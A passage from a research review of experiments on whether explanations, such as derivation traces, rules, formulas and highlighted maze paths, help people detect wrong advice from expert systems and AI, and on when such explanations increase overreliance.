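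Each of the thirteen participants worked through ten cases. For each case, they read a short description and nine monitor readings, then wrote down possible diagnoses and what they would do next. They then consulted ALARM and answered again. They had INSITE's explanations for half of the cases and not for the other half, which gave 65 assessments in each condition. Suermondt and Cooper matched the two sets of cases for difficulty and varied which condition came first. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

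| Number of assessments in which the participant... | ALARM only | ALARM with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| added at least one new incorrect diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| became more confident, in the anaesthetist's judgment | 19 | 31 |
| became less confident, in the anaesthetist's judgment | 10 | 4 |
| rated ALARM's model of the case as inadequate | 14 | 24 |
| rated ALARM's presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

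The top row shows an improvement in decisions, which few other experiments of the period found. ALARM gave the same advice in both conditions, but without explanations, some people formed a new wrong idea after receiving good advice. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that an unexplained change in probability can seem odd, so people misread or disregard it.

The fourth row is the most interesting for oversight. People who saw explanations were more critical of ALARM's model, even though its conclusions in these cases were reasonable, because they had seen how many possibilities the network left out. A doctor who knows about these omissions is better prepared for a patient who has one of the missing conditions. The evidence is weak, however. Suermondt and Cooper call the difference significant at p = 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and their tests treat the 130 assessments as independent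 although they came from only thirteen people.

The same readers also became more confident, which would be undesirable if the advice were wrong. Suermondt and Cooper had chosen cases that ALARM got right, to avoid misleading anyone, and they point out that better performance therefore meant more agreement with the program. They leave open whether explanations of a misleading conclusion would lead to false confidence or help people eliminate it. The critical ratings offer some hope that explanations would help, but the rise in confidence makes false confidence a concern.

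Part of INSITE's benefit probably came from helping people understand an unfamiliar kind of program. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference*, reports that an earlier explanation facility for probabilistic reasoning improved untrained users' understanding. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations*, report that people still have trouble with Bayesian networks, even though these count as transparent models. Rook and Donnell (1993), in *Human cognition and the expert system interface*, concluded that users of expert systems need a good mental model, meaning a working idea of how the program reasons, as well as a grasp of what its explanations contain. For example, a clerk who doesn't realise that the engine uses only the rules it has been given won't think to ask about a missing one, however clear the trace.

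Users may not acquire this understanding, or knowledge of the subject, just by working with a program that explains itself. In one experiment, 67 accounting students practised with an expert system that gave explanations, an expert system that gave none, or a paper-style aid with no automation. Both expert-system groups did worse than the paper-style group on a later test of what they had learned. This result is worrying for organisations that expect junior staff to become good overseers by reading traces.

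### What people did with wrong advice

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people incorrect advice, and 36 of them agreed with it every time. Because the advice was wrong, this experiment is more informative about overreliance than any of those above, despite its small sample.

Dijkstra found that those who always agreed reported less mental effort than the other group, found the cases easier and remembered less when he questioned them afterwards. He explains this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either think through an argument or respond to a cue, such as the apparent expertise of its source. On his interpretation, the people who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

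These results suggest that the explanation effect was not the main cause of the agreement. People who always agreed remembered the material less well than the others, but they should have remembered it at least as well if they had worked through the reasons and been persuaded. A trace can therefore fail in two ways. Some readers may follow it carefully and be drawn into its reasoning, while others barely look at it and accept the answer because a computer produced it. Including reasons against the conclusion might help the careful readers, but the others would skip those too.

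Effort may not explain the difference between Dijkstra's two groups, because people sorted themselves into the groups by how they answered. Someone who knew little about the subject might have missed the problem, and so found the cases easy, remembered little and agreed. The group of 35 also includes anyone who disagreed only once, so its members were not necessarily good at catching errors. Comparing people who agreed with people who didn't also can't show whether an explanation would have made agreement with the wrong advice more or less common.

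An experiment from the year before gives one reason people might trust a program without studying its advice. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice with the same arguments but varied whether it supposedly came from an expert system or a human adviser. People considered the expert system more objective and rational. They also thought the problem was easier when the supposed expert system's advice was written as production rules, the IF–THEN format of MYCIN and the carer program. Because a problem that seems easy doesn't seem to need checking, the format that makes a derivation trace possible to check may also make checking feel unnecessary. However, this result concerns how people saw the problem, not how many errors they missed.

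### When more acceptance is a benefit

Defenders of these studies can fairly reply that good advice is useless if people ignore it, so an explanation that persuades people to take it helps them. Gönül and colleagues cite experiments in which students kept ignoring a program's good advice even when they could see that it outperformed them and were paid for accuracy. They also cite evidence that managers at companies that use forecasting software often adjust the forecasts and make them worse. For people like these, relying too little on advice is more harmful than relying on it too much.

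Whether persuasion helps depends on whether the program or the person is more likely to be right. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed this with a simple probability example. A program is right 70% of the time, and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of them, but is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong. After rejecting advice, the person has less time left and gets only 40% of those cases right.

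```
accuracy = share accepted × program's accuracy
         + share rejected × person's accuracy after rejecting
         = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4
         = 0.55
```

The person does worse with the program than without it. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 50% to 90%, but the person still can't tell right advice from wrong, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 67%. The whole gain comes from accepting more advice, as with trace A in the carer example, and accepting everything unread would raise accuracy to 70%.

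Lehner and colleagues then allowed for a person who can tell the program's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The bottom row of this table applies their formula to the same program and a person who is better at telling them apart.

| How the person uses the program | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Accepts half of the advice, whether right or wrong | 55% |
| Works alone | 60% |
| Accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 66% |
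| Accepts everything | 70% |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice | 77% |

A person who accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice is overseeing the program reasonably well, but still does worse than someone who accepts all of it. With these numbers, a person who is equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice has to succeed more than about 78% of the time at each to do better than blind acceptance. This high bar is a good argument for trusting an accurate program when its mistakes do little harm and the person has no special knowledge.

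The argument fails if the program is less accurate than the person who would otherwise decide. If the program were right only 35% of the time on some unusual kind of case, the person in the example, who is right 40% of the time alone, would do better to reject its advice, and every extra acceptance would lower the score. A program could easily do this badly on some cases and still average 70%. The argument also relies on counting all mistakes equally, which would be wrong for a program that advises on meningitis.

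Readers are therefore justified in accepting the program's conclusion when evidence from outside the explanation shows that the program is more accurate than they are on that kind of case, and that a wrong acceptance does little more harm than a wrong rejection. Neither condition depends on the quality of the explanation. An office with such evidence could show its clerks the program's track record, or automate the decision, and get the same gain without printing a trace. The clerk is there for the remaining 30% of cases, where the only thing that helps is being better able to tell correct conclusions from incorrect ones.

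Lehner and colleagues thought that discrimination could be improved, but that few developers were trying. They cite a 1987 experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked dramatically improved users' performance. They also suggest that a program could warn people when they should probably ignore it, for example when a lot of data is missing or a small change in the input would reverse its advice. In the carer case, a line reading "no payslip on file for the claimant's partner" would direct the clerk to the doubtful premise before the clerk had formed a view of the claim. However, a developer trying to sell the program has little incentive to include such a warning.

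## Can people follow rules and proofs?

A clerk who can't follow a derivation is unlikely to find the faulty line in it. Comprehension tests measure whether people can follow one. For the carer example, the questions might be:

```
Predict       A claimant has an income of 1,200 and gives 36 hours of care.
              What will the program decide?
What if       The claimant in the trace gives 34 hours of care, not 40.
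              Does the decision change?
Trace a fact  Fact B turns out to be false.
              Which lines of the trace no longer hold?
```

The program will pay the first claimant. At 34 hours, the three rules no longer support payment. Without Fact B, lines 3, 4 and 5 all fail.

### Why a test says more than a rating

Asking people whether an explanation is clear doesn't test whether they understood it correctly. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested two explanations of a program's behaviour by asking 12 people whether each one made sense. For each explanation, 75% said it did, without rereading it. This is a reasonable check on the wording, since people will probably complain about a garbled sentence. But someone who misreads an explanation will also say it makes sense if their misreading is coherent. A clerk who reads the AND in Rule 3 as an OR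 would find the carer trace clear and predict the first decision correctly, but would get the what-if question wrong because they would think a low income alone was enough.

Some researchers now collect both kinds of answer. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants answer ten questions about two new loan-style applicants, including which single feature an applicant could change to get a particular score. They can't look the answers up, so they have to use what they learned earlier. They then rate how easy the explanation was to understand.

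People can pass one test of comprehension and fail another. Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) predicted an AI's outputs and described its rule in their own words. Among those who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the outputs, but only 12 of the 23 could state the rule. Nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Among those who saw explanations that were 85% correct, 17 stated the rule correctly, but nine of them predicted less than 80% of the outputs. A clerk who predicts well from a wrong idea of the rule might do fine for months and then mispredict an unusual claim.

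### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report the most detailed measurements in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or said whether changing one observation would make a difference. The rules stayed on the screen throughout.

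Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed 367, after dropping those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes over one question. Many of the people they dropped were just rushing to get paid, but the results still describe only people who could already use a simple set of rules. These are the estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly:

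| Change | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line of rules | about 1 second |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | about 2 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately by name, instead of spelling them out inside the rules | 8 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, not significant |
| A what-if question instead of a prediction | 9 to 21 seconds |

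An intermediate concept, such as "full-time carer", is one that the rules define in one place and use in another. Lage and colleagues had expected these concepts to help because they shorten the rules, but suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. By this result, people would use the carer rules faster if the office merged all three into "if income is below 1,500 and care is at least 35 hours, pay the benefit". Intermediate concepts probably slow people down less in a derivation trace, which puts the concept next to the fact that established it, so the clerk doesn't have to search for the definition.

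None of the changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people dealt with harder rules by taking longer. A clerk with six minutes for a claim can't always do that, so the complexity that slowed these participants might lead the clerk to make mistakes.

People were less accurate on what-if questions than on predictions. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of making a correct prediction. For example, if people got 95% of predictions right, they would get roughly 80% of what-if questions right.

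Participants mostly gave higher difficulty ratings when they took longer to respond, so the ratings carry some information about effort. The ratings reflect mistakes less well, and Lage and colleagues warn that crowd workers may simply dislike slow tasks because they earn less per hour.

### Tables, trees and weights

The same rules can also take the form of a decision table, with a row for each combination of conditions:

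| Income below 1,500? | At least 35 hours of care? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Yes | No | Do not pay |
| No | Yes | Do not pay |
| No | No | Do not pay |

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables with decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, which test a weighted combination of several values. People answered questions more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

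A table makes what-if questions easy to answer because the reader only has to find another row, whereas a derivation trace shows one route to one decision. From the carer trace and the text of Rule 2, a clerk can see that line 4 would no longer hold at 34 hours, but not whether the claim would still have been paid under another rule. However, a table with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows unless someone merges them. A table with no column for savings is also no better than the trace at revealing that the program lacks a savings rule.

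No single explanation format works best for every task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a total of 27,600 small tasks with two AI models, one that graded wine and one that sorted mushrooms. Some people saw rules drawn as a decision tree, some saw weights showing how much each attribute counts towards the answer, and some saw both. Weights helped most with the wine, where the attributes had fairly regular effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less regular.

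Two of their other results bear more directly on traces. People predicted the AI's answers significantly less well when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them, but with weights the difference was not significant. A clerk with the trace on the screen is therefore better placed than one relying on memory of similar traces read last week. People also did worse at what-if tasks than at predictions, as in Lage and colleagues' experiments. Lage's participants judged a change that somebody else had chosen, while Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to work backwards to find a change that would reverse the answer. The least effective way to do this was to pick whichever attribute came to mind most easily.

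### A valid derivation with a surprising conclusion

The rules in these experiments were simple to apply once the reader had found the right one, but logical proofs can be hard to follow even when they are very short. Many of the proofs that researchers have tested come from ontologies. An ontology, such as a hospital's catalogue of diseases and operations, is a collection of statements that define categories and how they relate. A program called a reasoner derives further statements from it.

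This derivation is adapted from an example by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *In the Head of the Beholder*, with invented office categories in place of their letters:

```
Premise 1   Every joint claim has an assessor.
Premise 2   Every assessor of a joint claim is both a staff
            member and an outside contractor.
Premise 3   Nobody is both a staff member and an outside contractor.
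```

Step 1      Every joint claim has an assessor who is both
            a staff member and an outside contractor.   Premises 1 and 2
Step 2      There are no joint claims.                  Step 1, Premise 3
```

Both steps are valid. A joint claim would need a kind of assessor that can't exist, so there can't be any joint claims. But the clerk has a drawer full of them.

None of the premises is about whether joint claims exist, so the conclusion seems unconnected to them. The reader has to imagine a joint claim, work out what would have to be true of it, and notice that this is impossible. The word "only" also makes Premise 2 sound as if it guarantees an assessor, but a joint claim with no assessors would satisfy it. Both steps of the proof therefore need Premise 1, which looks too obvious to matter.

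The clerk knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false too, but the derivation doesn't show which one. Premise 2 is the most likely, because someone who meant "some assessors are staff members and others are contractors" could easily have written "both". To find this mistake, the clerk needs to know how the office assigns assessors. The mistake could also lead to other wrong conclusions, since in standard logic any statement about all joint claims is true if there are none. The reasoner could validly derive both that every joint claim qualifies for payment and that none does.

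Adding steps to the proof wouldn't necessarily help the clerk. A reasoner might add a step that turns "nobody is both a staff member and a contractor" into "nobody is both a contractor and a staff member". That step is valid but only gives the clerk more to read. Leaving out Step 1 would shorten the proof, but the clerk would then have to work out how the premises interact.

### Four studies of proofs

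Alrabbaa and colleagues wanted to know which way of displaying a proof works best, and for whom. They compared text with tree diagrams, in which lines or arrows connect each statement to the ones it follows from.

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 students who knew some logic | Talk through four medical proofs | Short proofs rated easier than long ones |
| 101 people online | Decide which statements follow from others, and fill a gap in a proof | 16.0 of 24 correct on average |
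| 173 people online | Choose a valid replacement for a step, and find mistakes in a summary of the proof | 2.4 of 12 |
| 108 people online | Answer questions about simpler proofs | 2.3 of 6 |

The 16 students ranked the short tree as the easiest format and the long text as the hardest. The group of 173 also ranked trees above text, but they scored no better with trees. Being able to expand the proof step by step made no difference to their scores either. Someone choosing a display from the rankings alone would have expected an improvement that the test did not detect.

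Most people got nearly everything wrong, so this comparison had little chance of showing that one format was better. More than half of the 173 had never worked with propositional logic, the basic logic of AND, OR and NOT, and the proofs used nonsense words such as "woal" and "luxis". Alrabbaa and colleagues also suspect that some people hurried, because several finished the larger studies in under 15 minutes, while the averages were 51 minutes for the group of 173 and 44 for the group of 108. The scores are decent evidence that untrained people find formal proofs very hard, but weak evidence about trained staff reading five lines on a familiar subject.

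The researchers used nonsense words so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew instead of following the proof. In the interviews with the 16 students, which used real medical terms, participants sometimes spotted an odd premise immediately, without looking at the proof. One proof concluded that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand, which a person can reject without using logic. An office overseeing AI decisions would want reviewers to use that kind of knowledge. If reviewers have it, a plain list of the premises might serve them as well as the full derivation. Alrabbaa and colleagues leave this comparison to future work and expect it to show a larger effect than the choice between trees and text.

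People don't always prefer short explanations. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules in four subject areas. They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two areas people preferred longer ones. An extra condition can only make a rule apply to fewer cases, but a reader may mistake it for an extra reason to believe the rule. MYCIN's steroids rule had one condition about steroids and three that only set the context, so it might have looked better supported than it was.

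Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore distinguish a rule's comprehensibility, measured by the mistakes people make when they apply it to new cases, from its plausibility, meaning how likely people are to accept it as an explanation. They also ask whether the rule fits what people already know. Anyone could apply a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, and could get a perfect score on a comprehension test, but nobody should believe the rule.

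### The illusion of explanatory depth

In the interviews with students, Alrabbaa and colleagues excluded one person who had rated the proofs as easy without understanding them. Psychologists have studied this kind of mismatch since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

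*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The effect has replicated well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 people, reported in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*.

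Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Their participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells showed how far each detail had raised or lowered the estimate from the average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered it by 7 percentage points. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at several stages:

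| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On an eight-question test, people with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and those online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanation.

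Writing an explanation and taking the test barely changed how the online participants rated their own understanding. Their ratings dropped only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. With a moderator, people spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations, and many lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the AI worked. Chromik and colleagues conclude that self-explanation corrects people only if they are willing to put in the effort. An office clerk who misunderstands the program may never get a test score that reveals the mistake.

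The test was hard. The AI combined 100 decision trees, and most questions asked for its estimate to within a band of about 20 percentage points. People who hear they got two out of eight will probably lower their rating, even if it was reasonable. Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's actual understanding. It does show that how well people felt they understood the AI was a poor guide to how well they could predict it.

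### From loan scores to derivation traces

Nobody in Chromik's study read a derivation trace, and there are reasons to expect a weaker illusion of understanding with one. Following a trace is more like following a recipe than explaining how a zip works, and people judge their knowledge of procedures more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. The clerk can also see every step of a trace, so a clerk who claims to understand how line 4 follows from line 3 is probably right. The coloured cells in the study summarised a calculation that no participant could have carried out.

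The illusion is more likely to concern what the trace leaves out. One suspected cause is that people who can name a system's parts think they know how the parts work. "Full-time carer" is a familiar phrase, so line 4 can feel self-explanatory to a clerk who couldn't say why the threshold is 35 hours or whether night-time care counts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A clerk who processes claims quickly every day might mistake that skill for knowledge of the rules.

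Another suspected cause is that people can't easily tell when an explanation of something complex is complete. A derivation trace has a last line, so it can seem complete even when a rule is missing. A clerk who reaches that line has only followed this derivation, which still lacks the savings rule. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion may grow when people mistake a shallow explanation from an authoritative source for a deep one. An official printout with numbered lines could easily lead to that mistake.

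Chromik's results probably apply most directly to a clerk who has read fifty traces and now feels familiar with the whole program. Participants in that study also generalized from single cases to a theory of the AI, and they had trouble judging whether an unusual case was an exception or a sign of a general pattern. Fifty traces of ordinary claims might never include the rule for claimants who share care with a relative. Unlike the participants, the clerk can consult a printout of all the rules in a rule engine, though reading MYCIN's several hundred would have been a lot of work.

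The participants in these tests were mostly students or online workers with no training in the task, so experienced staff might do better. Researchers need a decision experiment to find out whether people who understand the reasoning go on to reject wrong decisions.

An office could still borrow the part of Chromik's procedure that worked by giving clerks a few what-if questions about real traces, including some that can't be answered from the trace alone, and showing them their scores. Most of Chromik's participants said going through the stages had helped them judge their own understanding.

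## Do people reject wrong decisions when they can see the reasoning?

People can understand every step of a derivation and still accept a wrong conclusion. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) studied understanding and acceptance separately, with one experiment on whether people understood a program's insulin advice and another on whether they followed it.

### If–then rules for insulin advice

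The participants, who did not have diabetes, imagined having type 1 diabetes and needing to choose an insulin dose before a meal. Each case gave three facts, such as the temperature and the hours slept, and the program advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group also saw a rule contrasting the advice with an alternative, for example that a temperature below 10 degrees called for a lower dose and one above 30 would have called for a normal dose. A second group saw two similar past cases, and a third saw no explanation.

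In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 cases, then predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones and picked the fact that decided it. The group shown rules was better at picking the deciding fact but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They also felt they understood the program better than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, how well people felt they understood the program had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice.

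For the second experiment, with 45 other people, the researchers gave the program some wrong thresholds:

| Fact | Correct threshold | Program's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise (lower dose) | more than 17 minutes | more than 20 minutes |
| Temperature (higher dose) | above 26 °C | above 31 °C |
| Expected tension (higher dose) | above 3 | above 4 |

These faults are like the outdated 35-hour threshold in the carer example. The program ignored the heat at 29 degrees, and a rule that mentioned 31 degrees would have accurately shown a bad premise. Participants could discover the faults during 18 practice cases because they were told after each one whether their decision was correct. The program was right in two-thirds of cases.

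Both groups given explanations followed the advice more often than the group given none, but neither made significantly more correct decisions. The researchers counted how often people followed advice without separating right advice from wrong, so they did not measure overreliance directly. But because there were only two doses to choose from, each extra time people followed right advice added a correct decision, and each extra time they followed wrong advice removed one. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, half of the extra advice people followed would have been wrong, although only a third of all the advice was wrong.

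Accuracy rose slightly, and with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The evidence that rules were persuasive is also weak. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.049) after the researchers excluded one person who had followed the advice a third of the time.

Several participants complained that the explanations gave no causal reason for the advice. Clancey found the same kind of justification missing from MYCIN. Such a reason might have helped participants remember that heat matters, but they might still not have known whether the threshold should be 26 or 31 degrees. Similarly, the causal chain from tetracycline to stained teeth does not determine the age limit for the drug.

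### The flat with three bathrooms

People might do better when common sense is enough to catch the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount.

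The researchers included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $700,000 more than a flat of the same size with one bathroom, because it didn't compare the numbers of bathrooms and bedrooms. This fault resembles the missing savings rule, except that anyone who has lived in a flat knows enough to notice it.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
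|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Smaller corrections |
| Prices scaled to the US average | 750 | Smaller corrections |
| People estimated every price before seeing the model | 1,000 | No significant difference |
| No warning about the odd layout | 397 | Smaller corrections |
| Warning about the odd layout | 403 | No significant difference |

The last two rows each cover half of the fourth experiment. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-factor formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But people who could see a formula corrected the large mistake less than those who couldn't. This is strong evidence that an explanation can improve comprehension and make oversight worse.

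Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat itself. Another possible cause is that, in the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed well, so they already had an overly high figure in mind. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the difference remained, so the guessing can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

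A derivation trace could distract a clerk in a similar way. Someone checking that 1,380 is below 1,500 may not ask why a household with two working adults has one payslip. A warning is easy to add if the program can recognise an unusual case. The researchers could write theirs because they had invented the flat, but an office would need a separate check for odd combinations of facts, and that check would miss errors in cases that look normal.

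Seeing the formula did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have improved their estimates. Participants also received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra for looking more carefully.

### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did pay participants for accuracy. They also chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do very well by accepting all of its answers. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

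One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. For logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote equally concise ones for the wrong answers. Of the explanations in these experiments, the arguments most resemble a written chain of reasoning, but they didn't record how the AI had reached its answer.

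On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they got 89% right, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they got 88% right. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence score in any of the three tasks.

The average combined two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as trace A did in the carer example and as the explanation effect would predict. But on the book reviews, an explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of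 the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people judged correctly by themselves, so participants may have learned to trust it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for the AI's second choice. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but it helped them less when the AI was right. In the main study, one version showed the second argument only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one.

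Participants' opinions of the AI would have predicted these results poorly. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations that included these counterarguments rated the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

### The argument from verifiability

Fok and Weld, who both worked on those experiments, propose a general reason why explanations disappoint. They want a person and a program to reach better decisions together than either would alone, and they argue roughly as follows:

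1. The pair can beat both of its members only if the person tends to accept the program's right answers and reject its wrong ones.
2. A person who can't tell whether a particular answer is right has to fall back on a general policy, such as always accepting the program's answers or always ignoring them. Neither policy beats the better of the two working alone.
3. An account of how the program reached its answer usually doesn't show whether the answer is right. A program can be wrong for a believable reason, or right for a bad one.
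4. An explanation therefore helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer more easily than by solving the problem from scratch.
5. Most tasks in these experiments don't allow this. For example, no explanation can verify a prediction that a particular defendant will commit another crime.

Where verification is possible, the benefit can be large. Suppose a person can always tell whether the program's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong:

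```
joint accuracy = program's accuracy
               + (1 − program's accuracy) × person's accuracy alone
```

In Fok and Weld's example, a program that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. A program that is right 80% of the time and a clerk who is right 60% of the time would together be right 92% of the time. This assumes the clerk is as accurate on the cases the program gets wrong as on the others, which may be optimistic.

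The second premise is too strong. Bansal's participants couldn't verify answers from a confidence score, but they still did better than the AI or unaided people because the score helped them decide when to be careful. Fok and Weld accept that people can use knowledge of when a system is likely to be wrong, as when a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. An explanation could help in the same way. For example, a line saying that the partner's payslip is missing would direct the clerk to the doubtful claim, even though it wouldn't verify anything.

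The third premise applies better to highlighted words than to derivations. A highlighted "wonderful" in a beer review doesn't establish that the review is positive. But if the facts in the carer trace are true, the rules are correct and no relevant rule is missing, the claimant must qualify. A clerk who confirmed all three conditions would have verified the decision by checking the program's reasoning. The fourth premise therefore matters most for derivation traces, because confirming those conditions may take as long as deciding the claim without the trace.

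Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 combinations of study and task. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the person and AI together didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, the explanation didn't allow verification and the pair did outperform both, but people also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair outperformed both. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and only five cases allowed verification. The tasks in those five, which included trivia questions and mazes, also differed from the rest in many other ways.

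### When a highlighted path helped

The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took within one task. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

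| Size of maze | Change | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | Add a highlighted path | No difference |
| 25 × 25 | Add a highlighted path | No clear difference |
| 50 × 50 | Add a highlighted path | Lower |
| 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Replace written directions with a highlighted path | Lower |
| 50 × 50 | Pay 50 cents for each correct answer, not 1 cent | Lower |

In a small maze, people can find the exit almost as quickly as they can check the path. In a large one, finding the exit is slow, but following the path is still fairly easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the medium maze too, and suggest that this maze wasn't hard enough. In an exploratory analysis, the path also made people more accurate on the hard mazes, so they were probably not just rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right.

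The written directions listed each step of the route in words, such as "left, up, right, up". Readers could have found the same mistakes by tracing the directions through the maze, but they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain all the information needed to find a mistake without making people more likely to reject a wrong suggestion.

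A smaller exploratory study made the errors easier to see by turning the path blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but a real program could add the blue line only if it could detect its own mistake, and then it shouldn't give the answer at all.

The last study tested whether people valued easier checking. Seventy-six participants chose between a larger reward for solving a maze without an explanation and a smaller one for solving it with an explanation. Out of a reward of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more credits to see the path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more to see the path than to get written directions. All of these results support the cost-benefit account, in which people accept answers unchecked because checking doesn't seem worth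 the effort, not simply because they can't resist an explanation.

### Which derivation traces resemble the path

A wrong path in these mazes always went through a wall that the participant could see. A rule engine's mistakes usually lie in its premises, such as a fact that is out of date, and every step of the derivation can still follow from them. A reader who checks the steps against those premises will find nothing wrong.

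A derivation trace therefore needs three things to work like the highlighted path: the decision must be hard to reach without it, the steps must be easy to follow, and the reader must be able to check the premises quickly. No experiment described here tested a full derivation trace in this way, but the maze results suggest how some invented cases would turn out:

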